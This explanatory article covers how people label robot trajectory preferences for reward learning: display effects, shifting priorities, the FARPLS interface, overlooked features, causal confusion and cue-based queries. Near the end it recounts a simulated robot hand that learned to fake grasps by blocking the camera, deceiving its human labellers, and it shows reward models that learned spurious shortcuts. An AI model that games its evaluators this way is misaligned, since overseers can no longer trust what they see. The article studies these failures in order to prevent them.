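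The type of display may matter more. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people judged how a small wheeled robot drove past obstacles and a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times: in a virtual reality headset, on video from above, and on video from the standing person's viewpoint. Between any two of these displays, people gave the same answer only 67% to 69% of the time. When their answers differed, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths on video and, in the headset, paths that kept further from the person. A policy trained on the headset labels passed the person at an average distance of 1.33 metres, compared with 1.20 metres for one trained on labels from the overhead videos.

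Some of this disagreement must be ordinary inconsistency, which the study couldn't measure because nobody judged the same pair twice on the same display. In Lyu and colleagues' study, people who saw a pair of can recordings twice on the same plain screen changed their answer 21% of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the display may account for only a small part of the disagreement. Still, using the same display throughout a project takes little effort, and de Heuvel and colleagues recommend it.

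### What twelve labellers found difficult

Before designing anything, Lyu and colleagues watched twelve people use the plain screen to compare recordings of a simulated arm. In each recording, the arm picks up one of six cans from a table and puts it in one of four bins. The researchers selected nine varied recordings, and each person judged all 36 possible pairs. Afterwards the participants watched a replay of their own screen and explained what they had been thinking. They were between 19 and 28 years old, and most knew little about robots.

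All of them put either safety or efficiency first. Safety meant avoiding collisions, keeping the can away from the table's edge and not squeezing too hard. Efficiency covered speed, time, distance travelled and power. They gave less weight to what the researchers call task quality, such as smooth movement and a good grip. Several said they would ignore the more specialised measurements that robotics engineers use, because they found them hard to interpret or unimportant.

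The interviews revealed three difficulties. The most common was deciding what to look for. Eight of the twelve couldn't settle on criteria that would still work for later pairs, because they knew too little about what the robot could do. Four had trouble judging whether a value was high or low. For instance, many people couldn't tell whether a path was long, because they didn't know the usual length.

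People also missed details. One participant didn't notice the can bumping the table, and half of the group mentioned details that were hard or impossible to see in the videos, such as contact force.

The third difficulty was staying focused. Three people reported boredom or mental exhaustion, and one called the session "incredibly tedious", although the labelling took only 15 minutes on average. Three others wanted to know how they were doing or whether the robot was improving. Many kept asking how many pairs were left.

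### Priorities that change during the session

One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as one of the worst outcomes, because he thought the robot probably couldn't pick it up again. After seeing the robot push a can over and still grasp it, he gave collisions less weight.

The labeller's values may not have changed. He had cared about whether the can would reach the bin, and he learned something new about the robot. But his labels changed, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single reward function produced all of them. Suppose a labeller compares 40 pairs of recordings that differ only in that a can falls over in one of them. In the first ten pairs, he always chooses the recording without the fall. In the other 30 he no longer minds, so he chooses it half the time. He has then chosen it in 25 of the 40 pairs, and the reward model learns a penalty of about 0.5 for a fallen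 can, which is too small for his early view and too large for his later one.

Psychologists have long argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than recalling them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the usual methods assume stable preferences that exist before anyone asks. People who grade the output of language models have the same problem. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed nine practitioners who needed criteria to grade but worked them out by grading. Some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this "criteria drift".

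It's unclear whether such changes are improvements. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people happened to see. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates preferences that reasonably depend on context from answers with no preference behind them and answers that change with the wording or order of presentation. By that standard, the labeller who learned that the robot could recover a fallen can had a good reason to change his mind, and his later labels deserve more trust. Someone who becomes stricter about collisions only because the last pair contained a spectacular crash has no such reason.

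Seeing the range of possibilities first can make people's choices steadier. In *Improving Preference Assessment*, Carlson and Bond (2006) had 68 students choose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one, on pages with small pictures of either dollar bills or clouds. The cheaper backpack was chosen by 46.7% of the students who saw dollar bills and 11.1% of those who saw clouds. Other students first read about the materials, straps and padding that backpacks can have, but learned nothing about the two on offer. In this group, seeing dollar bills no longer made students more likely to choose the cheaper backpack, and only 7.1% of those who saw them did so. Carlson and Bond think that reading about the features led people to form opinions such as "I like nylon" before they chose.

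The groups were small, and every student already owned a bag for carrying books, whereas few people have opinions about the path length of a robot arm. A preview might therefore help labellers more than it helped the students, because after twenty varied recordings labellers would at least know what a long path looks like.

A preview probably won't remove order effects completely. *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day, Bateman and colleagues, 2012) found strong order effects in surveys that ask people to make a series of choices. Showing people the choices in advance changed the pattern of these effects but did not eliminate them. *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments* (Day and Pinto Prades) reports that answers can depend on the particular sequence of questions as well as on how far into the survey someone is. *Learning how to choose*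 explains that answers tend to be more random at the start of a survey, which is a reason to begin with a practice choice. It also explains that the practice choice may set a starting point that biases later answers.

People who know the subject well may change their preferences less during a session. Most labellers have never seen the robot before, but the nurses in *Balancing the rota* already knew what a night shift was like. They made twelve choices between shift patterns. Their dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger as they went on, while their views on night work and pay remained fairly stable. The overall effect was small, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the nurses were clarifying their priorities or getting tired.

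The easiest precaution is to show each labeller a different, varied set of recordings before asking for any labels, so that no single starting point affects everyone. It also helps to repeat some of the first pairs at the end. If many answers have changed, the first batch is better treated as practice, which is possible only if the program saves the order in which each person saw the pairs.

### How FARPLS works

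FARPLS stands for Feature-Augmented Robot trajectory Preference Labeling System. Lyu and colleagues built it around the three difficulties that the twelve labellers had described. It keeps the two videos and the choice buttons, and adds the following steps:

1. **Measure the features.** A program calculates eleven features for every recording, such as the number of collisions, the largest force the gripper exerts and the total time. This is easy in simulation, where the computer knows the position of every object. On a real robot, counting collisions would require sensors or cameras that track all the cans.

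2. **Find the key moments.** The program marks each collision, the can's highest point, its closest approach to the table's edge, and the moments when the robot grips and releases it. The labeller can click a button to replay one of these moments in a loop. If the moment occurs in both recordings, such as the release of the can, both videos loop together.

3. **Group similar recordings.** The program compares how the features change over time, separately for safety, efficiency and task quality. It uses dynamic time warping, a method that stretches and compresses time so that two recordings can match even if one robot moves more slowly. It then averages the three distances and sorts the recordings into clusters.

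4. **Start with variety.** Until a labeller has seen a recording from every cluster, the program picks pairs from clusters that are new to them. After that, it gives priority to the pairs with the fewest labels. Among these, it favours pairs with very different features, unfamiliar combinations of clusters, and pairs on which earlier labellers disagreed.

5. **Chart what is unusual.** For each recording, the program finds the feature that is furthest from average and draws a chart of its distribution across the whole dataset. A green band marks the values near the average, a red line marks this recording's value, and a blue line marks the other recording's.

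6. **Repeat a pair and respond.** After the first 15 pairs, and then after every ten, the program repeats an earlier pair. If the labeller gives the same answer as before, a message praises them for being careful and thorough. Otherwise the message begins "Feeling tired?" and suggests a break.

To find the most unusual feature, the program uses the z-score, which is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation:

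$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the can's path is 1.2 metres long on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A recording with a path of 1.8 metres has a z-score of 3. If its force has a z-score of 1.5 and everything else is closer to average, the labeller sees a chart of path length.

This rule picks out unusual features, which don't always matter to the choice. If both recordings have unusually long paths, the labeller gets a single chart of path length, even if the only real difference is that one arm squeezed the can harder. Some participants wanted to see the full list of features and choose for themselves. One pointed out that the system doesn't show how severe a collision is, so a light touch counts as much as a crash.

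### What happened with 42 labellers

For the main study, Lyu and colleagues recruited 42 new people, mostly in their early twenties and again with little knowledge of robotics. Half used FARPLS and half used the plain screen. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats. The pairs came from 30 recordings, which make 435 possible pairs, so each group labelled every pair about five times. The plain screen also repeated pairs and showed a progress bar, but it chose pairs at random and gave no charts, key moments or messages.

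The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows whether the researchers judged each result statistically significant.

| Measure | Plain screen | FARPLS | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency on repeated pairs | 0.79 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | Yes |
| Comparing was mentally challenging | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence in own labels | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
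| May have overlooked important details | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |
| Could easily establish criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
| Criteria covered later situations | 3.86 | 5.05 | Yes |
| System helped to identify important features | 4.10 | 5.76 | Yes |
| Process was boring | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |
| Received feedback on performance | 2.95 | 4.81 | Yes |

The gain in consistency is one more matching answer out of ten per person. People varied a lot within each group, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, since a labeller who misses the same collision twice will give the same wrong answer twice.

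FARPLS users took nearly nine minutes longer, or about five seconds more per pair. In the time they needed for 115 pairs, someone using the plain screen could have judged 160. Both groups got faster, but the FARPLS group sped up more, so the difference might shrink in a longer session.

Some of the survey results are weaker than they look. For the ratings that differed, the researchers report one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. With two-sided tests, the difference in boredom would no longer be significant, and the difference in how easily people established criteria would be barely significant. The better ratings for feedback are unsurprising, because only one of the screens gave any.

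### What people overlooked, and how sure they were

After the session, Lyu and colleagues went through the eleven features with the 21 people who had used the plain screen and asked which ones they had noticed.

| Feature | What the program measures | People who overlooked it |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage | Total rotation of the joints, as a rough substitute for power | 18 |
| Contact force | Largest force the gripper exerts | 14 |
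| Orientation | Largest angle between gripper and can | 8 |
| Speed | Average speed of the gripper | 7 |
| Speed smoothness | Total acceleration of the gripper | 7 |
| Grasp position | Largest offset between gripper and can during the grasp | 7 |
| Path length | Distance the gripper and can travel | 6 |
| Time | Time to reach, grasp and move the can | 6 |
| Distance | Can's closest approach to a table edge, and its greatest height | 2 |
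| Trajectory smoothness | Total change in the gripper's direction | 2 |
| Collision | Contacts between objects, except between the fingers and the chosen can | 0 |

On average, each labeller overlooked between three and four features. Power and force, which nobody can see directly in a video, account for a large part of this. Without those two, the average is about two features out of nine. These remaining oversights matter more for judging the screen, because the information was there and labellers still didn't use it, which can leave the reward model without a training signal for those features.

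The table relies on what people remembered after more than a hundred pairs. Six people said they hadn't noticed time, although the two videos played side by side and one usually finished first. Some of them may have seen the difference without thinking about it. The zero for collisions means only that everyone knew to look for them, and people may still have missed some.

The FARPLS users said they had noticed all eleven features, but this proves little because the system had told them about those features. They were just as likely as the other group to suspect that they had overlooked something important. The average answer in both groups was close to 4, the middle of the scale, so people seem to have little idea of what they have missed.

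Lyu and colleagues conclude that labellers may be overconfident. Labellers who used the plain screen contradicted themselves on about a fifth of the repeated pairs and missed features, but they were not significantly less confident than the FARPLS users. The researchers link this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of less skilled people to overestimate their performance.

The evidence for overconfidence is weak. An average confidence rating of 4.81 out of 7 is only moderate, and the more consistent group was slightly more confident. With 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Comparing the confidence of the least and most consistent individuals would be a better test, but the researchers compared only the group averages.

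Labellers' confidence is a poor substitute for checking their labels. People in the virtual reality study felt more confident with the headset, but the study did not show that their answers were more reliable. Discarding the labels of unsure people may also remove the work of the most careful labellers.

### Why consistency improved

FARPLS combines at least four changes: a different order of pairs, replays of key moments, charts and feedback messages. Lyu and colleagues tested them only as a package, so nobody knows which ones helped. Users rated starting with varied pairs 6.2 out of 7 for helpfulness, and gave the messages 5.0 for making the work less boring. But they had never tried another order, so they had little basis for judging the effect of this one.

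The feedback messages could have raised consistency without improving anyone's judgement. Labellers receive praise for giving the same answer twice, so an attentive labeller could work out what earns the praise and try to remember earlier answers. The messages also treat every change of answer as a lapse, so labellers are asked whether they are tired even when they have a good reason to revise an answer, such as having just learned that the robot is able to pick up a fallen can.

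Another possible explanation is which pairs were repeated. Each check draws at random from all the pairs judged so far, so early pairs have more chances to come up. The first 15 pairs make up a seventh of the total but account for about 3.5 of the ten repeats. In the FARPLS group, the early pairs deliberately combined contrasting recordings, so many were probably easy to answer the same way twice. The early pairs in the plain-screen group were random. A fairer test would give both groups the same pairs to repeat.

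The small pool also made the task unusual. Each of the 30 recordings appeared in an average of seven of a person's 105 pairs, so people could get to know them. In a project with thousands of recordings, nearly every video would be new to the labeller. All 30 recordings also showed successful attempts, so the pool had no failures to learn from.

The biggest gap is that the researchers didn't train a reward model or a robot, which they say was because they had too few participants and labels. But each group produced 2,205 labels, about three times the 700 that were enough for Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots. Having only 30 recordings was probably the bigger limitation, because a reward model needs examples of more than 30 ways of moving a can. Until someone trains robots on both sets of labels, we won't know whether the extra nine minutes per person lead to better robot behaviour.

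### When showing a feature changes the answer

A chart can help labellers notice something they already care about, but it can also make them care about something just because it is on the screen. Both effects would make the labels more consistent, but only the first makes them a better record of what people want.

Some of the second effect is likely, because people's choices in the delivery game shifted towards the numbers that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed beside the paths. The charts in FARPLS may push labellers towards favouring average behaviour. A red line far outside a green band looks like a warning, even when the recording is unusual because it is exceptionally fast or smooth.

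The screen in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displays each segment's return above the animation, to help when two segments are hard to tell apart. In some comparisons, most labellers still preferred the segment with the lower return because the one with the higher return looked clumsy or indirect. Only five volunteers took part, and the comparison shown in the paper is an example, not a measure of how often this happened.

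Displayed features may have the most influence when two recordings are close in quality. One FARPLS user said he would turn to features such as power when his main criteria, such as collisions and smoothness, couldn't separate the two recordings. That seems reasonable if he would want his own robot to save power, and people in the first study had said they would consider power and force if they had the information. Relying on power is less reasonable if he did so only because there was a chart of it and he had to choose something.

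A project can test for this by showing the charts to a random half of its labellers and giving everyone the same pairs in the same order. If the charts only reveal details that labellers would otherwise miss, the answers should change mainly on pairs where those details are hard to see. If labellers also give more weight to a feature that was already obvious, such as which robot finished first, the charts are changing their priorities.

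## Features the labeller could see but overlooks

A feature is *non-salient* when labellers care about it and could see it in the video, but miss it because they are watching something else. If they choose differently once a chart of the feature appears on the screen, they may not have noticed it before.

Suppose an arm jolts while carrying an open can, and the labels show no preference against jolts. The labellers may have missed the jolt, in which case the labels are wrong and someone should point out the jolts. The camera may have been too far away to show it, in which case pointing it out won't help and the recordings have to change. Or the labellers may have seen the jolt and not minded, in which case the labels are right and the robot doesn't need to avoid jolting.

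The labels alone look the same in all three cases, but asking again with the feature pointed out can distinguish the cases. The table shows what to expect for two recordings that differ only in how much the robot jolts, when some labellers just choose and others first say which recording jolted more.

| Situation | Can they say which jolted more? | Choice without the cue | Choice with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
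| Overlooked | Yes | Evenly split | The smoother one |
| Missing from the video | No | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Noticed, but unimportant to them | Yes | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Noticed and taken into account | Yes | The smoother one | The smoother one |

Labellers quite commonly overlook jolts. In the FARPLS study, a third of those who used the plain screen said they hadn't noticed how smoothly the gripper's speed changed.

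### A choice model with attention in it

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a labeller takes everything in the return into account. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, relax this by giving each feature an attention weight:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\Big(-\sum_{l}\beta_l\,w_l\,\big[\phi_l(A)-\phi_l(B)\big]\Big)}$$

Here $\phi_l(A)$ is the amount of feature $l$ in trajectory A, $w_l$ is how much the labeller cares about it, and $\beta_l$ is how much attention the labeller gives it. If every $\beta_l$ is 1, this is the ordinary model. If $\beta_l$ is 0 for some feature, the labeller chooses as if that feature didn't exist.

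Take a labeller whose reward is speed minus twice the jolt, and two trajectories:

| Trajectory | Speed | Jolt | Return | Return without the jolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 |

When the labeller pays full attention, B leads by 1.5 and the labeller chooses A with a probability of 0.18. If the labeller misses the jolt, A leads by 1 and the probability rises to 0.73. Most labels then favour A, which the same person would usually reject after a closer look.

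With an attention weight of 0.4 on the jolt, the two features cancel out and people choose A half the time. The ordinary model would treat A and B as equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce split votes, but which trajectory the robot imitates hardly matters when the options are close and may matter a lot when the difference is hidden.

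Labels also can't separate inattention from indifference, because attention and importance appear in the formula only as a product. Someone who gives jolts a weight of 2 but an attention of 0.4 chooses exactly like someone who gives them a weight of 0.8 and full attention. Xing proves more generally that choice probabilities alone can't separate rewards, attention and habits such as favouring the left-hand video. A larger neural network or more data of the same kind won't help. Separating them requires a different kind of data, such as answers to a second round of questions with a cue.

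### Why more labels make the error firmer

Random mistakes cancel out over many labels, but these mistakes all err in the same direction. Suppose everyone misses the jolt, and 73% of labels on pairs like A and B favour A. With 100 labels, the estimated lead of A over B has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.4. With 10,000 labels, the interval narrows to about 0.96 to 1.04. The true value is −1.5, so the additional 9,900 labels only make a wrong estimate more precise.

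Having several people judge each pair doesn't solve this either. A labeller who misses the jolt chooses A 73% of the time, and a majority vote among nine such labellers chooses A 93% of the time. Their agreement and the reward model's accuracy on new labels from the same people would both look like signs of quality.

If people notice the jolt a little, more labels do help, but many more are needed. Xing calculates that the number of labels needed to tell which of two close options is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of full attention requires about 100 times as many labels.

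When attention varies from pair to pair, the Bradley–Terry model can rank options wrongly even if the majority choice is right in every pair. In an example from the same paper, options X, Y and Z have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people choose X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% of the time, and Y over Z 88% of the time, because the difference between Y and Z is the easiest to see. If each pair gets the same number of labels, the model ranks Y first, because Y wins more comparisons in total (0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, against 1.20 for X).

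This kind of distortion can produce gaps that don't add up. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between X and Y plus the gap between Y and Z should equal the gap between X and Z, but here the first two add up to 2.4 and the third is 0.4. Xing found mismatches of this sort, beyond what chance would produce, in people's votes on chatbot answers. The check works only when attention is uneven. If everyone always ignores jolts, the labels fit a reward for speed perfectly and all the gaps add up.

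### When two features go together

A reward model can also fail to capture a feature that every labeller noticed. If the smooth recordings in a pool are also the slow ones, labellers who prefer smoothness produce the same labels as labellers who prefer slowness. The reward model may then reward slowness, even though every label is correct.

Researchers call it *causal confusion* when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent trained on this game can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

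Until 2022, the evidence for this in preference learning was mostly anecdotal. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) then studied it systematically on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They made recordings of varying quality by mixing random actions into the behaviour of a skilled policy. A program that knew the true reward labelled the pairs, so no labeller could overlook a feature. They trained a reward model on these labels and a policy on the reward model, then compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

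The table shows how often the robots succeeded. The accuracy figures are for the largest set of labels and measure how often the reward model ranked new pairs correctly.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, 780 labels | Success, 7,140 labels | Success, 52,326 labels | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
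| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Adding many more labels helped a lot with feeding but very little with the other two tasks. The reward models also scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the problem was the rewards, not the policy training.

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the direction instead of the closeness, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the robot folded its arm and spun much faster than in any recording.

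Tien and colleagues then removed the inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as the speed of the joints. This greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the model had misused an input it needed, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch helped a lot with scratching. This could have been computed from the existing inputs, but the model hadn't learned to do so.

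The reward model in these experiments was trained once, on a fixed set of labels. Labellers shown recordings of the new policy should quickly notice an obvious fault, such as a spoon behind someone's head. But if the new policy only jolts a little more than the old one, they could overlook the jolting again.

### Asking for the reason

One way to separate features that go together is to ask people why they chose what they did. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) followed each comparison of two simulated drives with a *feature query*, asking which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They assume that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the gap. Between A and B, the jolt contributes 2.5 and speed only 1, so an attentive labeller should name the jolt.

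Ten people answered 20 questions with the feature query and 20 without. The researchers trained one reward on each set of answers and showed people the resulting driving. People chose the driving learned with feature queries 74% of the time. In a smaller pilot, people's comparisons were also more accurate with feature queries. For two drives whose returns differ by 1, the fitted noise levels imply that people would pick the better one 83% of the time without feature queries and over 99% with them.

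The feature queries may have made people look more carefully, but the program had also chosen easier pairs for these queries, ones that differed in only a few features. Basu and colleagues let people answer "I don't know" to a feature query, which improved learning in simulation. However, learning got worse when the program tried to predict who would give that answer and chose its questions accordingly.

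Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use reasons in ordinary language, such as "because the cube is larger". One network turns each recording into a vector $\phi$, and a language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$. The program then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

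$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part yields its own share of the reward. Training pushes the first share to predict the label on its own and the second to be the same for both recordings. If a labeller chose a recording because the cube was larger, the cube's size has to explain the choice, and its colour shouldn't contribute. A milder version only requires the first share to differ more between the recordings than the second does.

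To test this, they simulated a robot that should always handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube had the same colour throughout each task. For example, it was always red when the robot had to pick it up. Then they swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models trained on two tasks still ranked the recordings correctly in the pick-up task.

| Labels per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
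|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 57% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 54% | 61% | 62% | 76% |
| Reasons with the split, strict version | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |

The other two methods did noticeably better with 2,000 labels than with 1,000, so Hwang and colleagues overstate a bit when they say that these methods soon stop improving. But 2,000 labels without reasons still produced worse results than 200 with them.

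With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was 78% at 1,000 labels, almost as good as with reasons for all of them. The differences were larger when the models worked from camera images. A model trained on labels alone was right only 17% of the time after the swap, far worse than guessing, so it was evidently judging by colour. With reasons, accuracy rose to 71% after training on two tasks and 96% after training on four. But in the original version without images, the method did worse than labels alone on one of the four tasks, pulling a cube, where it ranked 86% of pairs correctly against 91%.

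Reasons help when the labeller knows what mattered and the reward model doesn't. A program produced all the labels and reasons in these tests, and its reasons were always true. People can only give reasons they are aware of, so their reasons can do harm when they have overlooked something. A labeller who misses the jolt will choose A "because it's faster", and the strict version will then push the model to treat the jolt as irrelevant.

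*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to the choice. Its method creates extra training pairs by swapping the values of that feature and keeping the label. If the labeller overlooked a feature that matters, this can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Suppose C has a speed of 3 and a jolt of 0.25, and D has a speed of 2 and a jolt of 1.5. A labeller who misses the jolt still correctly chooses C because it's faster. The program then swaps the jolts and records that a speed of 3 with a jolt of 1.5 beats a speed of 2 with a jolt of 0.25. Those are the values for A and B, and a full judgement would usually favour B.

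In their own study, 36 people compared mushrooms using rules the researchers had given them, so they knew which features counted. Describing the important features took them no significant extra time, whereas rating every feature did. This suggests that asking people for reasons adds little time, but the study didn't test what happens when they don't know what to look for.

### Telling people where to look

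If labellers may have missed a feature, someone else has to bring it up. Asking a separate question about each criterion does this as a side effect. Finding out which features people neglected and asking only about those takes fewer questions.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, looked for neglected features in demonstrations, in which people guide the robot's arm by hand. A feature's value, such as the distance to a laptop, tends to vary less across people's demonstrations when they pay attention to it. A program used this to guess which features people had neglected. It couldn't distinguish accidental neglect from indifference, so the robot named the feature and asked for new demonstrations.

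In a study with 12 people and a real arm, only the demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the learned reward on average. Watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far didn't help, and people often misjudged which feature it was getting wrong. But the gain depended on the program giving more weight to the named feature when it learned from the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all the groups, the differences were no longer significant. So anyone who gives labellers a cue should record which answers came after it.

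In *Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, the same researchers replace the new demonstrations with comparisons. The program starts with a probability distribution over the possible feature weights, known as a *prior*. It builds this from the demonstrations and treats three kinds of features differently:

- If people demonstrated a feature carefully, the program keeps what it learned about the weight.
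- If they neglected a feature that matters, it discards what it learned and considers all weights equally likely.
- If a feature is irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight near zero. A language model decides which features these are.

The program then picks the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Its uncertainty is only about the neglected features, so it mostly picks pairs that differ in those. The labeller also sees an explanation that names the neglected feature, with a request to focus on it.

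In simulations without explanations, the new prior beat the usual one by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. Twelve people then compared simulated arms carrying a mug of coffee. The mug had to stay upright, near the table, and away from a laptop and a person. Each participant tried both priors with and without explanations, and did two tasks of ten questions in each of the four conditions. In one task the earlier demonstrations had neglected the laptop, and in the other the person.

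Both parts significantly improved the learned reward. They helped about equally on their own and most when combined. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The table shows how demanding people found the work, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average workload | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prior | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| New prior | 25.1 | 17.2 |

These results are encouraging for such short sessions, but if people look only at the feature the cue names, their answers contain no information about how to balance it against the others. In the example, someone who looks only at the jolt chooses A with a probability of 0.08, when a full judgement would give 0.18. The jolt, previously ignored, now has too much influence on the labels. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse as more answers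 came in. With the usual prior, explanations eventually did worse than no explanations.

Some participants noticed the conflict. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked being the one to balance the features. Overall, participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the cue as the program learns more about the neglected feature, but they haven't yet tested how to do so.

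The study also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. A program generated the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis of what was missing. In a real project the diagnosis could be wrong, which would mean throwing away good information about a feature that people had demonstrated carefully.

More importantly, the participants were told that all four goals mattered. No cue pointed to something they might have been indifferent to, so the study can't show whether cues distinguish indifference from inattention. It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from people looking more carefully. Some of it may have come from the program, which treats an answer given after an explanation as a judgement about the named feature alone. A change of this kind accounted for much of the gain in the earlier study.

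### How to check for a neglected feature

Someone with an existing set of labels can check it as follows. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but each step follows from the evidence above.

1. List the features that could matter. Labellers can't supply the whole list, since the aim is to find what they missed, so it's worth asking the people who will use the robot and those who have repaired it. Features with a fitted weight near zero deserve particular suspicion. Add one feature that shouldn't matter, such as the distance to an apple.

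2. Check which features go together. For every pair, calculate the difference in each feature, and then the correlations between these differences. By a rule of thumb from regression, a correlation of 0.95 means that it takes about ten times as many labels to separate two features. If they never come apart, no number of labels will separate them, and the project needs new recordings.

3. Find pairs that differ mainly in one feature. In simulation, one can make them by replaying the same motion with one object moved. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, used this idea for corrections. When the robot had to avoid a laptop with a cup beside it, none of their models could learn from corrected robot motions that the laptop was what mattered. One of them could when the motion stayed the same and the laptop moved. The researchers made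 all the corrections themselves, so it remains to be seen how other people would use the method. For a jolt, one would keep the scene the same and smooth out the motion.

4. Show the pairs to new labellers, and give a random half of them a cue. The two halves should be different people, because nobody can go back to not having noticed something. Those with the cue should first say which recording has more of the feature. If they can't, the recording is at fault.

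5. Compare the answers. If the cue moves the share choosing the jolting recording from 60% to 45%, it takes about 170 answers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It takes more if each person answers many questions, because one person's answers tend to be alike. If the cue about the apple changes people's choices too, they are probably just following the cues.

6. If people did neglect the feature, collect new labels on pairs where it conflicts with something else, such as a fast, jolting attempt against a slow, smooth one. Pairs that differ only in the jolt are good for finding out whether people care about jolts, but most people will choose the smoother recording whether they care a little or a lot. The cue should ask them to consider jolts along with everything else, since a request to focus on jolts could make them forget about speed.

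## Events the video does not show

In 2017, a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp objects learned to only appear to grasp them. It moved between the camera and the object, and the people comparing its recordings mistook this for a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The original account is OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work of Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI didn't report how the researchers noticed the problem or how many labels it affected.

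*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the single viewing angle. From one angle, a hand on an object can look much the same as a hand some way in front of it.

The robot could learn to block the camera's view of the object without any information about the camera. If the hand passes in front of the object in some early recordings, labellers will prefer those recordings, the reward model will learn to reward that position, and training will make it more common. Holding an object takes precise control of the fingers, while blocking the view only takes moving the hand to the right place, so the robot is likely to learn to block the view first.

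Unlike an overlooked jolt, the gap between the hand and the object wasn't in the picture, so looking harder wouldn't have helped.

### What recordings leave out

| Missing information | Example | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | The gripper squeezes a carton almost hard enough to burst it | Force sensor in the gripper |
| Power use | The motors strain to hold the arm outstretched | Log of the motor current |
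| Hidden contacts | The hand covers its own fingertips | Second camera or touch sensor |
| Depth | The hand hovers in front of the object | Lines in the scene, second camera or depth camera |
| Events outside the clip | The can rolls off the shelf after the recording stops | Longer recording or a photograph taken later |

People will answer questions about things they can't see. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared two sets of 200 pairs of robot videos. They were told to use only what was in the videos, yet their criteria included "Force / Effort Control". All three chose the same video in 78.5% of pairs in one set and 80% in the other, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But they gave one overall answer per pair, so the agreement doesn't show that they could judge force. They may also have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same visible signs.

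*LessMimic* (2026) describes a humanoid learning to sit down on a chair and stand up again. The important contact happens behind the robot, where its front camera has a poor view. The robot never succeeded with the front camera alone, but it succeeded 31% of the time on average with a rear camera. A person judging the front camera's video would also have a poor view of that contact.

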